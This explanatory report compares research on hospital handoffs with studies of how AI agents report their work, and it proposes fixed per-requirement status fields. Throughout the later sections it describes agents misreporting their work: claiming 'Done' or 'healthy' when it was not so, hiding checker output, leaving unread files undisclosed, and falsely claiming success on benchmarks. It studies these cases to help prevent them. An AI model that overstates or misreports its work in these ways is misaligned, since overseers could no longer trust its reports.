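Reviewers searched 1,465 medical records for 37 kinds of clue that an adverse event may have occurred. One clue was a dose of naloxone, a drug that reverses the effects of opioids. It may mean that the patient had received too much of an opioid, so the reviewer would read further to find out what had happened. A second reviewer, a doctor, then judged each suspected event.

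The rate of preventable adverse events was 60.4 per 1,000 days in the hospital in both periods. Staff didn't notice an improvement either. In a survey before the change, 41.5 percent said important information often got lost at shift changes, and 44.8 percent said so afterward.

Despite the matching rates, the trial could have missed a modest benefit from I-PASS, since the confidence interval runs from a 26 percent fall in preventable adverse events to a 34 percent rise. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a much larger fall, from 12 to 4.5 percent. The 30 percent reduction at the nine hospitals lies just outside the interval, so I-PASS is unlikely to have had an effect that large in the Argentine units, at least in the first few months.

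### A tablet checklist and a dummy

A German trial tried to rule out the Hawthorne effect by giving the comparison group a checklist too. Verholen, Vogt and colleagues (2021) tested ISBAR3, a version of SBAR that adds identification, read-back and risk, in *Do Digital Handover Checklists Influence the Clinical Outcome Parameters of Intensive Care Unit Patients?* Seven intensive care wards at a hospital in Aachen used ISBAR3 on a tablet in some months and, in others, a dummy checklist called VICUR, which covers matters such as vaccination and insurance. The researchers randomly assigned which checklist each ward used first. They didn't tell the doctors what either checklist was for, so any extra care from taking part in a study should have affected both.

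Doctors found the dummy checklist irrelevant and easily recognized it as the control, according to Verholen and colleagues. They used the real checklist in only 25.4 percent of possible handovers and the dummy in 15.8 percent. The two groups did not differ significantly in deaths, length of stay or returns to intensive care. But since about three-quarters of handovers in the ISBAR3 months didn't use ISBAR3, the trial provides little evidence about what the checklist does when doctors use it. It is better evidence that giving busy doctors a format, with brief instructions for the tablet and no training in the checklist itself, won't get most of them to use it.

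The two versions of AHRQ's federal review of structured handoffs contradict each other on one result from this trial. The January 2025 report says that patients in the ISBAR3 months had better organ-failure scores in their first 24 hours. The journal article published that April, *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* by McCarthy, Motala and colleagues (2025), says that the scores were worse.

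The journal article is right. A higher score means more organ failure, and Verholen and colleagues found significantly higher scores in the ISBAR3 months. They think the patients in those months were probably sicker when they arrived. This is plausible because the difference appeared within a day of admission and doctors weren't using the checklist for most handovers.

The difference is also smaller than the reported 2.19, because the formula behind that number counts the gap between the two checklists four times. The average gap is a little over half a point, on wards where the average score was between about 6.5 and 9.3. The trial's main outcome, the score on the second day, did not differ significantly. The first-day result isn't good evidence for or against the checklist.

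### Handovers from ambulance crews

A newer study, *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover Between Rescue Services and Pediatric Emergency Department Staff* (Bietke, Lang and colleagues, 2025), examined whether receiving staff remember more after a structured handover. ISOBAR is another format related to SBAR. The researchers observed 107 handovers from ambulance crews to a children's emergency department in Germany between May and December 2024. The study is known as the COPTER-PED trial, but it was not randomized.

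The researchers first watched ordinary handovers, then introduced ISOBAR with a poster and spoken reminders, took both away, and brought them back. This design is more informative than a single before-and-after comparison. If handovers improve with the poster and reminders, get worse without them and improve again when they return, coincidence is a less likely explanation.

Between the first phase and the last, the average number of key facts in a handover rose 22 percent, from 6.70 to 8.15, and handovers did not get significantly longer. Doctors interviewed 15 minutes after a handover remembered 16 percent more key facts than at the start of the study, and nurses about 10 percent more. But the study's main outcome, a score for how efficiently crews passed on key facts, gives weaker support. It rose from 8.43 to 8.84 when ISOBAR was introduced, fell to 8.52 without the reminders, and rose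 to 8.74 in the last phase, which was not significantly higher than the first score.

Only about half of the handovers in the later phases followed ISOBAR, and following it made no significant difference to the efficiency score or to what the staff remembered. Bietke and colleagues conclude that clear communication matters more than sticking to the format. That may be right, but the reminders could also have made crews more careful in general, in which case ISOBAR itself may have contributed little. Adherence was highest in the phase without posters or reminders. The study did not measure whether the children did better.

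### The dispute over I-PASS

The federal review rates the evidence that I-PASS reduces errors and adverse events as moderate, even though neither randomized trial found a significant benefit to patients. It rates the evidence for SBAR as low. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge the trial results for I-PASS and note that the favorable evidence comes almost entirely from its developers, while studies elsewhere with stronger designs more often found no benefit. A separate review, *Physician inpatient handoffs* (2025), describes the research on improving handoffs as mixed and also finds few randomized trials.

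The reviewers first rated the I-PASS evidence as low because most of it came from before-and-after studies. According to AHRQ, they then raised the rating by one level for reasons that included a plausible theory of how I-PASS prevents errors and the success of similar methods in other fields, such as aviation. They also gave credit for how well the studies described the hospitals and how the program was introduced. The rating therefore depends partly on reasons to expect that I-PASS works, as well as on patient outcomes.

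McCarthy and colleagues offer two explanations for the disappointing results outside the developers' own studies. The outcomes may not have been sensitive enough to show a benefit, and the hospitals may not have introduced the whole program. The patient outcomes in this table help readers judge the first explanation.

| Study | Design | Main patient outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-hospital I-PASS study | Before-and-after | Medical errors and preventable adverse events | Errors fell 23%, preventable adverse events 30% |
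| Tam and colleagues | Cluster randomized | Errors among patients handed off, transfers to intensive care, deaths | No significant difference |
| Parent and colleagues | Stepped-wedge | Length of stay, time on a ventilator, return of the breathing tube | No improvement |
| Jorro-Barón and colleagues | Stepped-wedge | Preventable adverse events | 60.4 per 1,000 days in both periods |
| Verholen and colleagues | Cluster randomized, with each ward using both checklists | Organ failure, deaths, length of stay, return to intensive care | No significant difference in the main outcome |

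The first explanation fits the trial by Parent and colleagues well. It also fits the German trial, whose researchers suggest that deaths are too insensitive a measure because a faulty handover rarely kills anyone. It fits the Argentine trial less well, because that trial counted preventable adverse events, as the nine-hospital study had done.

However, researchers at the nine hospitals also recorded harmless errors, and errors of all kinds were about five times as common as preventable adverse events. The Argentine reviewers looked only for harm, so they could have missed a fall in harmless errors. About a third of the preventable events they found were hospital-acquired infections, which a better handoff would probably rarely prevent. But harm from medication didn't fall either, with 10.4 events per 1,000 days before the change and 10.8 after.

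The second explanation doesn't fit the Argentine trial well either. The program there had the same main parts as the American one. Two of the six units missed the target of having 70 percent of the people involved in handoffs attend role-play. But the doctors' use of the format rose so sharply that a failure to adopt it can't be the main reason for the result.

Defenders of I-PASS can still point to other differences. Four months may be too short for harm to fall, and the study covered only six units. Intensive care staff also watch their patients closely, so they may catch a problem that the handoff missed. A general ward at night has fewer staff for each patient, so a missing instruction could matter more there. But the Argentine reviewers worked at the hospitals they were assessing and knew which period each record came from. If that influenced them, it probably made the program look better.

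The full I-PASS program probably prevents some errors on general wards, but the effect may well be smaller than the nine-hospital figures suggest. In the Argentine trial, doctors went from almost never using parts of the format to using them nearly every time, without any measurable fall in harm, so good adherence is weak evidence that a format makes patients safer.

The SBAR studies can't show how much following the format matters. McCarthy and colleagues cite an earlier review of SBAR in which ten studies measured clinical outcomes, but none also measured how clearly people communicated or how closely they followed the format. If patients did better in one of those studies, nobody could tell whether clearer messages were the reason.

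The adherence measures in the Argentine trial show whether doctors covered illness severity or restated the main points, but not whether the information was correct. Counting the headings an agent filled in on a work report template would have the same limit.

The theory that helped raise the I-PASS rating also applies only partly to agents. It depends on the sender knowing something important that a better routine will help the receiver learn. That describes an agent that knows a test is still outstanding and forgets to mention it, but not one that claims to have read files it never opened.

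## What gets left out or misstated

Clinical handoffs most often fail because someone leaves out information that the next clinician needs. Yang and colleagues found that false claims in agents' reports most often overstated what the work had achieved. Part of this difference arises because the clinical researchers mostly searched for missing information, while Yang and colleagues started from statements that a user had disputed. Each group could therefore easily miss what the other found.

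### What covering doctors were not told

Today's Hospitalist's *Exploring a weak link in hospital care* (2006) describes an early attempt to classify handoff failures. Vineet Arora and her colleagues at the University of Chicago interviewed 26 interns (doctors in their first year of training) after nights when one intern had covered for others. They asked whether anything bad had happened, or almost happened, because of an inadequate handoff. The interns described 25 incidents from those nights and 21 of the worst they could remember from the past year.

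Arora's team sorted the causes into omitted content and failure-prone communication. The most common omission was an active medical problem. One intern took more than six calls about a patient's high blood pressure, which nobody had mentioned even though it had been a problem for two days. Other doctors left out medications, treatments, or pending tests and consultations. The communication failures included illegible notes, handoffs without a face-to-face conversation, and an extra handoff at midnight to a doctor who never spoke to the morning team.

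In 21 of the 25 incidents, the intern was left unsure what to do. Many then read the chart, examined the patient or found a colleague who knew more. This wastes time, but a doctor who knows that something is missing can look for it. Staff had no such warning in five of the worst events, in which the written handoff omitted the patient's do-not-resuscitate order and they resuscitated the patient. Resuscitation is the default, so the omission gave them no reason to ask.

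The written handoffs also contained errors, such as wrong room numbers and out-of-date medication lists.

Interns can report only the gaps they notice. In 2006, researchers at another teaching hospital avoided this problem by taping handoffs among eight medical teams. The recordings covered 503 patient handoffs, which lasted a median of 35 seconds. The researchers checked for the patient's current condition, hospital course, resuscitation status and tasks for the night, and judged how clear the language was and how noisy the room was. The patient's current condition was left out most often. It was missing from half of the spoken handoffs and 62 percent of the written ones.

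Interns described a patient's current condition less often when handing off a colleague's patients than when handing off their own (43.2 percent compared with 57.3 percent). This mattered because the day team often handed patients to an on-call intern, who handed them to a night doctor a few hours later. In 46 of 211 second handoffs (22 percent), the on-call intern left out or misstated something important from the first handoff. The night doctors rarely noticed unless the patient came to harm. An agent that reports what its subagents told it is in much the same position as the on-call intern.

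Some handoffs included the right information but were too vague to act on. One resident handed off an alcoholic patient with a fast heartbeat and said that if the patient's anxiety looked like withdrawal, "please feel free to treat that as such." The resident didn't ask the covering doctor to check for withdrawal, and the written handoff left out the patient's drinking history. The patient went untreated for several hours and deteriorated sharply that night. An observer checking only whether the resident mentioned withdrawal would have found nothing wrong.

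### Counting omissions against a list

To measure omissions, researchers first list the items a complete handoff should contain. An observer then listens to each handoff and marks which items come up. The omission rate is the share of listed items that nobody mentions.

*A partially structured postoperative handoff protocol improves communication* (2020) reports on HATRICC, a study of transfers from the operating room to two surgical intensive care units. Trained observers followed 68 transfers before the hospitals introduced a new protocol and 97 afterward. The protocol required clinicians to talk at the bedside and use an information template. The average number of topics omitted, out of 13, fell from 4.7 to 3.7. For patients who were new to intensive care, it fell from 4.7 to 3.0.

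Teams that followed more steps of the protocol omitted less, which suggests the protocol contributed to the improvement. The teams covered one more topic, but the average handoff grew from 4.1 to 8.0 minutes. Deaths in intensive care and length of stay did not change.

A smaller study shows how much of an improvement may come from the checklist itself. *The impact of a structured handover checklist for intraoperative staff shift changes* (Nasiri, Lotfi and colleagues, 2021) describes 120 handovers observed during operations at two Iranian hospitals, using a list of 17 items. The staff were either scrub staff, who work with the sterile instruments, or circulating staff, who support them from outside the sterile area. The researchers observed 60 ordinary handovers, trained the staff, and then observed 60 more, some with a checklist on the wall and some without.

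Scrub staff who used the checklist omitted 12.1 percent of the items, compared with 18 or 19.5 percent before the training (the results section and the abstract give different figures). But trained staff who didn't use the checklist omitted 15 percent, so the checklist itself may account for only about three percentage points, or half an item out of 17. The difference was about the same for circulating staff, who omitted 14 percent with the checklist and 16.9 percent without it. The researchers did not randomize the handovers, so even this small difference may have another cause.

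Software may soon be able to do the observer's job of noting which items a handover covers. In *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts* (2026), Conway, Hada and colleagues had two nurses mark which items from a hospital checklist came up in 203 synthetic handover transcripts, then tested how well AI models could do the same. GPT-5.2 with an optimized prompt scored 0.85 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed items and false alarms. A tool like this could remind a nurse to mention allergies before going home.

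These counts don't show whether the information is true. If a nurse says a patient has no allergies but the patient is allergic to penicillin, the observer still marks "allergies" as covered.

An observer needs something to compare a handoff with to find false items in it. Dusse, Pütz and colleagues compared 97 spoken handovers at a German hospital with the patients' written records, using a list of 55 items, in *Completeness of the operating room to intensive care unit handover* (2021). In three handovers, the doctor described the surgery differently from the chart, but a count of topics would have marked the surgery as covered. Either the doctor or the chart could have been wrong, but the discrepancy shows where someone should check.

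Dusse and colleagues also show why a raw omission rate can mislead. Doctors mentioned long-term medication in only 6 percent of handovers, but the receiving doctor could find it in the file. Doctors never mentioned chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition that can make it harder to take a patient off a ventilator. Both count as omissions, although leaving out the lung condition is probably much more dangerous.

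### How agents misstate their work

Yang and colleagues began with 1,221 examples that Tang and colleagues had labeled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They compared each disputed claim with the records of the session and classified 339 of them. Another 56 remained unresolved because the records didn't show what had happened. The classification has four categories and eleven subtypes:

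- Overstated task success (235 claims, 69.3 percent). The agent claims that the work is complete or correct when a required part is missing or faulty (110 claims), promises that the software handles a situation that it doesn't handle (71), or treats a real edit or a limited check as proof that something works (56).
- Misreported observations (45 claims, 13.3 percent). The agent gets a quantity wrong (11), misdescribes what it did or when (13), or misreports the result of a check (21).
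- Faulty technical explanations (42 claims, 12.4 percent). The agent presents a guess about a cause as established (25) or gives an incorrect rule for how a tool or program behaves (17).
- Misattributed evidence (28 claims, 8.3 percent). The agent credits information to the wrong source (3), work to the wrong object, such as a different page of an app (13), or a result to the wrong version (12).

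The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims belong to more than one category.

The agent that reported "Done" after pushing its work to the wrong place overstated how complete the task was. The user wanted it to update a pull request that took its changes from a branch (a separate line of work) in the contributor's fork, a personal copy of the repository. The tests had passed, but the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository instead. The user then saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report.

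The agent's first repair attempt also failed. It pushed to the branch name it thought the pull request used, but the pull request didn't change. It eventually worked out that the right branch was in the fork and pushed the merged work there. This time it checked the pull request itself, which now contained the work and was ready to merge.

The agent that reported a live service as "deployed and healthy" had just pushed a fix for it, but when the service passed the health check, it was still running the version without the fix. Yang and colleagues class this as a result credited to the wrong version.

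Repeating the tests or the health check would not have caught either error. The first overseer had to look at the pull request, and the second had to find out which version was running.

Other overstatements happen when an agent checks only part of the path a user's request takes. One agent raised a service's default search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the serious security findings. But the app's search page set its own limit of 100 on every search, so the new default had no effect.

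Misreported observations vary more in how much they matter. One agent created four new to-do files and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14, when it was 10. The files existed, so only the number needed correcting. Another agent ran a code checker, filtered out all of its output except a line showing that it had checked 236 files, and reported "All clean." That line didn't show whether the checker had found any errors, and a later check found one. An overseer who believed the report would have had no reason to check again.

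Fixing these problems took a median of three more user turns and 5.57 minutes of recorded agent activity. In the longest tenth of cases, it took at least nine turns. These figures include repairs to the work as well as corrections to the report, so inaccurate reporting didn't cause all of the extra effort.

The 69.3 percent share describes errors that a user noticed and the agent admitted, so it may not hold for all false claims. A user who finds that a feature doesn't work will probably object, but may never discover that the agent gave the wrong reason for an earlier fault. If so, overstated success makes up a larger share of these cases than of false claims in general.

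Undisclosed gaps are also largely absent from the classification, since it covers only claims that agents made.

### Clinical omissions and agents' misreports compared

This table sets the clinical failures beside their nearest counterparts in agents' reports.

| Failure in a clinical handoff | Nearest counterpart in an agent's report | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Active medical problem omitted | Known defect or unread file omitted | Close, but an undisclosed gap has no category in the agent classification |
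| Pending test or consultation omitted | Unfinished check omitted | Close, with the same limit |
| Medication or treatment omitted | Change to the code or system omitted | Close, with the same limit |
| Reason for a decision omitted | Unsupported cause or incorrect technical rule | Partial, because the doctor gives no reason and the agent gives a bad one |
| Out-of-date medication list | Result credited to the wrong version, as in the "healthy" deployment | Close |
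| Wrong room number | Wrong quantity, or work credited to the wrong object | Close |
| Illegible handwriting | None | No counterpart |
| No category | Claim of complete work when a required part is missing, as in "Done" | No counterpart |
| No category | Promise that the software handles a situation that it doesn't handle | No counterpart |
| No category | Real edit or limited check treated as proof that something works | No counterpart |

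The last three rows make up the whole category of overstated task success, the most common kind of misreport in the agent study. Neither clinical classification covers this kind of misreport, such as a doctor reporting that they gave a treatment the patient never received.

Doctors may still make such claims without it showing up in these studies. Arora's team asked about handoffs that had caused trouble, and an intern who believed a false statement might never have connected it with a later problem. In the taped handoffs, we can't tell from the tapes alone whether what the doctors said was true.

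Still, the comparison suggests which agent errors a hospital format might help with. A heading for pending tests could remind an agent to mention a check it hasn't run. It is less likely to help an agent that wrongly believes its work is finished, because that agent will write "none" under the heading. That may leave the overseer worse off than a blank space would, since a blank could have prompted a question.

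### Clinical notes written by language models

Language models now draft clinical notes too, and reviewers can compare these drafts with the patient's record. Several research teams count omissions separately from hallucinations, which are statements with no basis in the record, and have found that language models writing in a clinical format make both kinds of error.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* (2025) describes 50 handoff summaries that GPT-4 wrote to fit the I-PASS headings. Emergency clinicians gave them a median rating of 4 out of 5 for quality and usefulness. They also noted six omissions, including medications and laboratory results, and disagreed eight times with the model's description of the patient's stability, vital signs or tests. The first I-PASS heading is for stability, so a summary can have every heading filled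 in and still mislead the next doctor about how sick the patient is.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) examined summaries of 100 emergency visits. Of the GPT-4 summaries, 47 percent omitted something clinically relevant, 42 percent contained a hallucination and 10 percent misstated information from the record. The omissions were mostly in the patient's history and physical examination, while the hallucinations and misstatements were most common in the plan. An error in the plan is especially risky because the next clinician may act on it directly.

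Newer results suggest that hallucinations have become rarer, although the studies aren't directly comparable. From August to October 2025, doctors on one hospital unit received nightly summaries drafted with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In feedback on 100 of them, the doctors reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. But most of the feedback was on drafts the doctors had chosen to use, which were probably better than the rest.

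*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports a similar pattern in 147 sets of comments from 10 physicians, who mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. One hallucination changed "moderate" to "severe" in describing a patient's narrowed heart valve. A one-word error like that could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment, so a low count of hallucinations doesn't necessarily mean low risk.

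Physicians also make unsupported statements. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, 22 senior doctors reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or a model had written them. The model's summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies, but the physicians' were just as likely to contain hallucinations, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: LLM-Produced Discharge Summaries Comparable to MD-Produced Ones*. The researchers suggest that some physicians knew things nobody had yet entered in the notes, so a statement can be true even if the record doesn't support it. This explanation is less likely for an agent, because what it learns during a task normally comes through the transcript.

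A Dutch comparison of 292 pairs of discharge summaries, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, also found that the model's summaries were less complete than the physicians'. Reviewers rated the two about equally for correctness.

The closest clinical match to a false completion claim comes from *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (2026), by Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues. They had GPT-4o summarize 31 phone calls about transferring patients with suspected heart attacks. Several times, the model listed a drug as given when the doctor on the phone had said only that it was being considered or was ready to give. A receiving doctor who believed the summary might not give a drug the patient still needed.

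The template may have contributed to these errors. It called for a list of "medications administered" and had no separate place for drugs that were only planned. It also called for the number of minutes since the chest pain began, which callers didn't always give, and in 7 of the 31 summaries the model inferred a time that nobody had stated. Wrenn and colleagues suggest asking only for times the callers explicitly discussed, though they didn't test other templates. A work report could have the same problem if it has a place for tests that passed but none for tests the agent never ran.

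*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system in Taiwan whose model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. The developers told the model not to introduce new values and required nurses to check every note, but they still judged the remaining risk unacceptable. They stopped using the model to organize vital signs and had the system display the recorded measurements directly.

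## Stating what is done and what is still open

An agent's report should give each requirement of the task its own status, chosen from a short fixed list with options for unfinished and unchecked work. Without such options, a template can lead to false entries, as when GPT-4o filled in "medications administered" with drugs that a doctor had only considered. No study has tested whether a status field reduces agents' false completion claims. In the closest experiments, agents had to declare an outcome at the end of each run, and many declared success after failing. The main benefit of a status field is probably that the agent must either admit a gap or make a specific false statement that someone can check.

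### Five statuses and their conditions

A status field has a closed set of values if the agent must pick one of the listed options and can't make up its own. Each value also needs a condition for using it. These five cover most situations:

| Status | When the agent may use it | What the agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Done and checked | It finished the work and ran a check that would have failed if the requirement were not met | The check and its result |
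| Done, not checked | It finished the work but ran no such check | The check that remains |
| Partly done | It finished some of the work | How much it finished and what remains |
| Blocked | It can't continue until someone or something else acts | What is missing and who can supply it |
| Not started | It has done none of the work | The reason |

The conditions for using each status label matter more than the labels. In one case, an agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for OpenCode. The test would have passed even if the plugin could not start in the real program, so the right status for "plugin starts in OpenCode" was "done, not checked".

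A single "done" hides gaps because it covers several requirements at once. The agent that pushed its work to the wrong place had to at least merge the changes and update the user's pull request. Its 225 passing tests supported a "done" for the merge but didn't check the pull request. If the agent had had to report the pull request's status separately, it might have looked at the page and seen the problem. It might also have written "done and checked" and cited the tests, but then the overseer could have noticed that the tests didn't cover the pull request.

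Large requirements need a count as well as a status, since "partly done" could mean one file or all but one. In the payments review, GPT-5.6-terra didn't report that it had left 85 modules unread. If the report had required an entry for "modules read", the agent would have had to write "136 of 221" or give a false number, and a reader could have checked the number against the transcript.

This is an improvement only if someone checks, because an overseer who doesn't may find a false "221 of 221" more convincing than a vague sentence. Asking about scope was not enough in OverclaimBench, so some agents will probably fill in the new field falsely too.

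The agent should draw up the list of requirements from the overseer's request, preferably before the work begins. If it makes the list afterward, it can leave out whatever it skipped. If the report also gives one status for the whole task, that status should be "done and checked" only when every requirement is.

### Robots that had to declare an outcome

In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents have to end with an explicit claim. The agents wrote code to control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, such as stacking bowls or dropping bottles in a bin. They could see camera images and feedback from the robot. The researchers told them to call a function named "done" when they had completed the task or could not proceed. The call included a written report and a true-or-false claim of success. A hidden program then checked the physical result.

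Nine systems, each a model and the software that runs it, made 75 attempts apiece. They failed 491 of the 675 attempts.

| System | Failed attempts | Correctly reported failure | Falsely claimed success | Made no claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI | 20 | 14 (70.0%) | 3 (15.0%) | 3 (15.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5 in the researchers' software | 38 | 14 (36.8%) | 13 (34.2%) | 11 (28.9%) |
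| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 41 | 12 (29.3%) | 11 (26.8%) | 18 (43.9%) |
| Six other systems combined | 392 | 32 (8.2%) | 47 (12.0%) | 313 (79.8%) |

Gemini 3.6 Flash made 19 of the 47 false claims in the last row, GPT-5.6 Sol made 9, Kimi K3 made 7, Qwen 3.8 Max made 6, Grok 4.6 made 5, and Claude Sonnet 5 made 1. Sonnet made a claim in only 5 of its 75 attempts, so its low number is not a sign of candor.

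Across all nine systems, when agents failed and made a claim about the outcome, they claimed success 74 times and admitted failure 72 times. Giving agents an explicit way to report failure was therefore not enough to make them use it reliably. Astra and the two Opus systems wrongly reported failure after only 2 of their 126 successes.

Astra did much better than the others, making false claims in 3 of the 17 failed attempts where it made any claim. It is also the newest model, so agents may be getting better at admitting failure. But it failed only 20 times, and its software may have contributed to the result, since no other model ran in it. These agents also had to judge from images whether a bowl was in the right place, so some of the false claims were probably honest mistakes. False claims are harder to excuse when an agent is reviewing files, because the transcript lists what it opened.

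A true-or-false claim also can't describe partial success. In 89 of the failed attempts, the robot met at least one intermediate requirement, such as getting one of three bottles into the bin. An agent that had put two of the three bottles in the bin could claim only success or failure, and the overseer couldn't learn from either claim which bottle was still on the table.

### A longer list of statuses

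*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more statuses to choose from. It tested 20 models on 1,000 short tasks in simulated houses, such as finding an object or opening a refrigerator. The agents saw only the view in front of them and received no confirmation that an action had worked. To finish, an agent had to submit a report with one of eight statuses and a brief justification. The statuses included "success", "fail", "unsafe" and "invalid", as well as labels such as "open" and "closed" for tasks that asked about an object's state.

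Some models reported too early, while others often failed to report. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a false report in 69.9 percent of the tasks and GPT-5.4 in 54.0 percent. These figures include wrong labels, such as "open" for a closed microwave. The rates for false claims of success alone were 65.0 and 30.2 percent, respectively. InternVL3.5-38B used up its allowed steps without reporting in 66.1 percent of the tasks. It reached the goal in 399 tasks but never reported in 201 of them, instead spending most of its remaining steps moving around.

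For each of the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined in detail, between 65 and 88 percent of the false claims of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress, meaning it had not moved closer to the object or changed anything relevant. The agents may have misjudged what they saw, or they may have used "success" as a default way to end the task. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

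The prompt warned agents not to report success just because the result looked plausible, which is something like a condition for using the word "success". When Chen and colleagues removed the warnings for 20 open-weight systems, the share of tasks that agents both completed and reported correctly changed by at most 4.8 percentage points. Some models tended not to report, with or without the warnings. The test did not include Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5.4, but it suggests that a general warning in the prompt has little effect. A condition that requires the agent to name its check might do more, but nobody has tested one here.

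Better information about failed actions had mixed effects. In another test, the software notified agents when something blocked their path or an object was out of reach. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but the number of tasks it both completed and correctly reported barely rose. GPT-5.4's rate fell by only 3.6 points, and for some models false reports became slightly more common.

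Limiting answers to a fixed set of values lets software catch entries of the wrong kind. RoboBrain2.5-4B got no credit on any of the tasks about an object's state because it answered "success" or "fail" instead of giving a label such as "on" or "open". Software could reject such an answer and prompt the model again, but this check would not catch a false "closed", because "closed" is a valid answer.

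### Runs that stop at a limit

Most agents work under a limit on time, cost or tool calls. If an agent reaches the limit, the run may end before the agent can write a report. Of the 354 CodeActionBench attempts without a claim, 352 ended this way and one ended because of a software error. Nine of the 354 had succeeded.

A missing report is therefore a poor guide to whether the work is finished, and it is neither a false claim nor an admission. Counting all three together can also distort comparisons. Among the failed attempts in which Claude Opus 5 made a claim, 48 percent of the claims were false both in Claude Code (11 of 23) and in the researchers' software (13 of 27). As a share of all failed attempts, false claims of success seemed less common in Claude Code (26.8 percent, against 34.2 percent) because the model ran into limits more often there.

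These runs need a sixth status, "stopped at a limit", which the software running the agent should set because the agent may be stopped before it can. The overseer should treat each requirement's status as unknown unless the agent has already recorded it. An agent that updates the list as it finishes each requirement will leave a usable record even if the run stops suddenly.

The extra status also helps the overseer decide what to do next. A higher limit may be enough for an agent that was still making progress, but it would probably do little for InternVL3.5-38B in the tasks where the model had already reached the goal and kept going.

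### Task states in agent protocols

Developers already have standard ways to record the state of an agent's task, but these omit several distinctions an overseer needs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents pass tasks to one another.

Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* defines five statuses: working, input required, completed, cancelled and failed. General Intelligence Systems' *Protocol Operations* lists eight states for A2A: submitted, working, input required, authentication required, completed, failed, canceled and rejected. The table compares both sets with the statuses proposed above.

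| Situation | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Done and checked | Completed | Completed |
| Done, not checked | Completed | Completed |
| Partly done | No status | No status |
| Blocked, waiting for the user | Input required | Input required, or authentication required |
| Blocked, waiting for someone else | No status | No status |
| Not started | No status, since a new task usually begins as working | Submitted |
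| Stopped at a limit | No separate status | No separate status |

In MCP, a task counts as "completed" even if the tool returns an error, for example because a deployment failed. The error appears inside the result. "Failed" is for errors in the protocol's own messages, although a server may also mark a task as failed once the task's allotted lifetime runs out. An earlier MCP definition put tool errors under "failed". Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, presents the change as a clearer separation between protocol errors and task errors. That makes sense for a program that needs to know whether an answer has arrived, but a person who sees "completed" could easily think the deployment worked.

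A2A's definition is closer to ordinary usage. According to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a completed task "has finished successfully", though the definition doesn't require anyone to have checked. The Agentic AI Foundation describes an A2A task as having only one state at a time, along with a history and the files or other output the agent produced. A task with ten requirements therefore gets one state for all ten.

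Software that supports A2A also doesn't always preserve its status distinctions. The A2A specification recommends the authentication state when an agent needs another credential partway through a task, with a message giving the details. But Corti, a company whose software supports the protocol, shows both this state and "rejected" as "failed" on one of its two interfaces, with an explanatory message. Someone who looked only at the status couldn't tell a missing credential from a refusal.

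The protocols' states mainly indicate whether software should wait, respond or stop. Both protocols allow a fuller report in the result, so developers could add a status for each requirement without changing either standard.

### Writing open items as actions

An overseer still has to take in what an agent has marked as unfinished. Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, studied how often doctors take in what a colleague hands off to them. They interviewed interns at a Chicago children's hospital after handoffs that covered 72 patients. The outgoing interns predicted what their colleagues would name as the most important information about each patient, and the incoming interns then made their own lists. Both groups could look at the written handoff.

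In handoffs between interns, the most important item failed to get through 60 percent of the time, although the outgoing intern believed it had. The two interns also disagreed about the reasons for 60 percent of the items. Both still rated the handoffs highly. These problems occurred under good conditions. According to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010), the interns met in a designated room, supervised by more experienced doctors.

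The handoffs successfully communicated 65 percent of to-do items, 69 percent of guidance on what might happen and 38 percent of plain facts.

This suggests that agents should write open items as actions where they can. "The release manager needs to migrate the customer table before Thursday's launch, or new accounts will fail" gives the overseer the task, owner, deadline and consequence, which they would have to work out for themselves if the agent wrote only "The customer table has not been migrated."

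The evidence for this is limited. Chang and colleagues compared different items, not the same item worded in two ways. To-do items may have been communicated more often because they were shorter, or because they mattered more to a doctor about to start a shift. An incoming intern may also have heard a fact without considering it important enough to list. The study did not test whether naming a person helps, although I-PASS also includes an owner for each task.

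If an agent reports only what needs to happen next, the overseer can also miss what the agent has not done. "Run the payment tests before release" sounds like routine advice, and an overseer might assume that the agent had already run them once. The agent should therefore state the status with the action: "The work is done, but I have not run the payment tests. The release manager needs to run them before launch."

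### Deciding what the report must mention

Some hospitals have rules for what a handoff must cover. In the Vancouver trial, Tam and colleagues used a rule called iHAND, which told doctors to hand off any patient who met at least one of five criteria:

- investigations pending, such as a scan or blood test without a result
- a bed in a high-acuity unit, for patients who need closer care
- abnormal vital signs in the past 24 hours
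- new admission in the past 24 hours
- dying.

The criteria came from earlier research and from focus groups with eight senior physicians and six of the residents who covered nights. In a separate analysis of 90 patients, the criteria correlated moderately with whether a patient needed a doctor's assessment overnight.

Most of these criteria are facts in the patient's chart, so the day doctor doesn't have to guess what will matter overnight. But covering doctors were not significantly more likely to say they received sufficient handoffs from the trained teams (65.2 percent) than from the others (60.9 percent).

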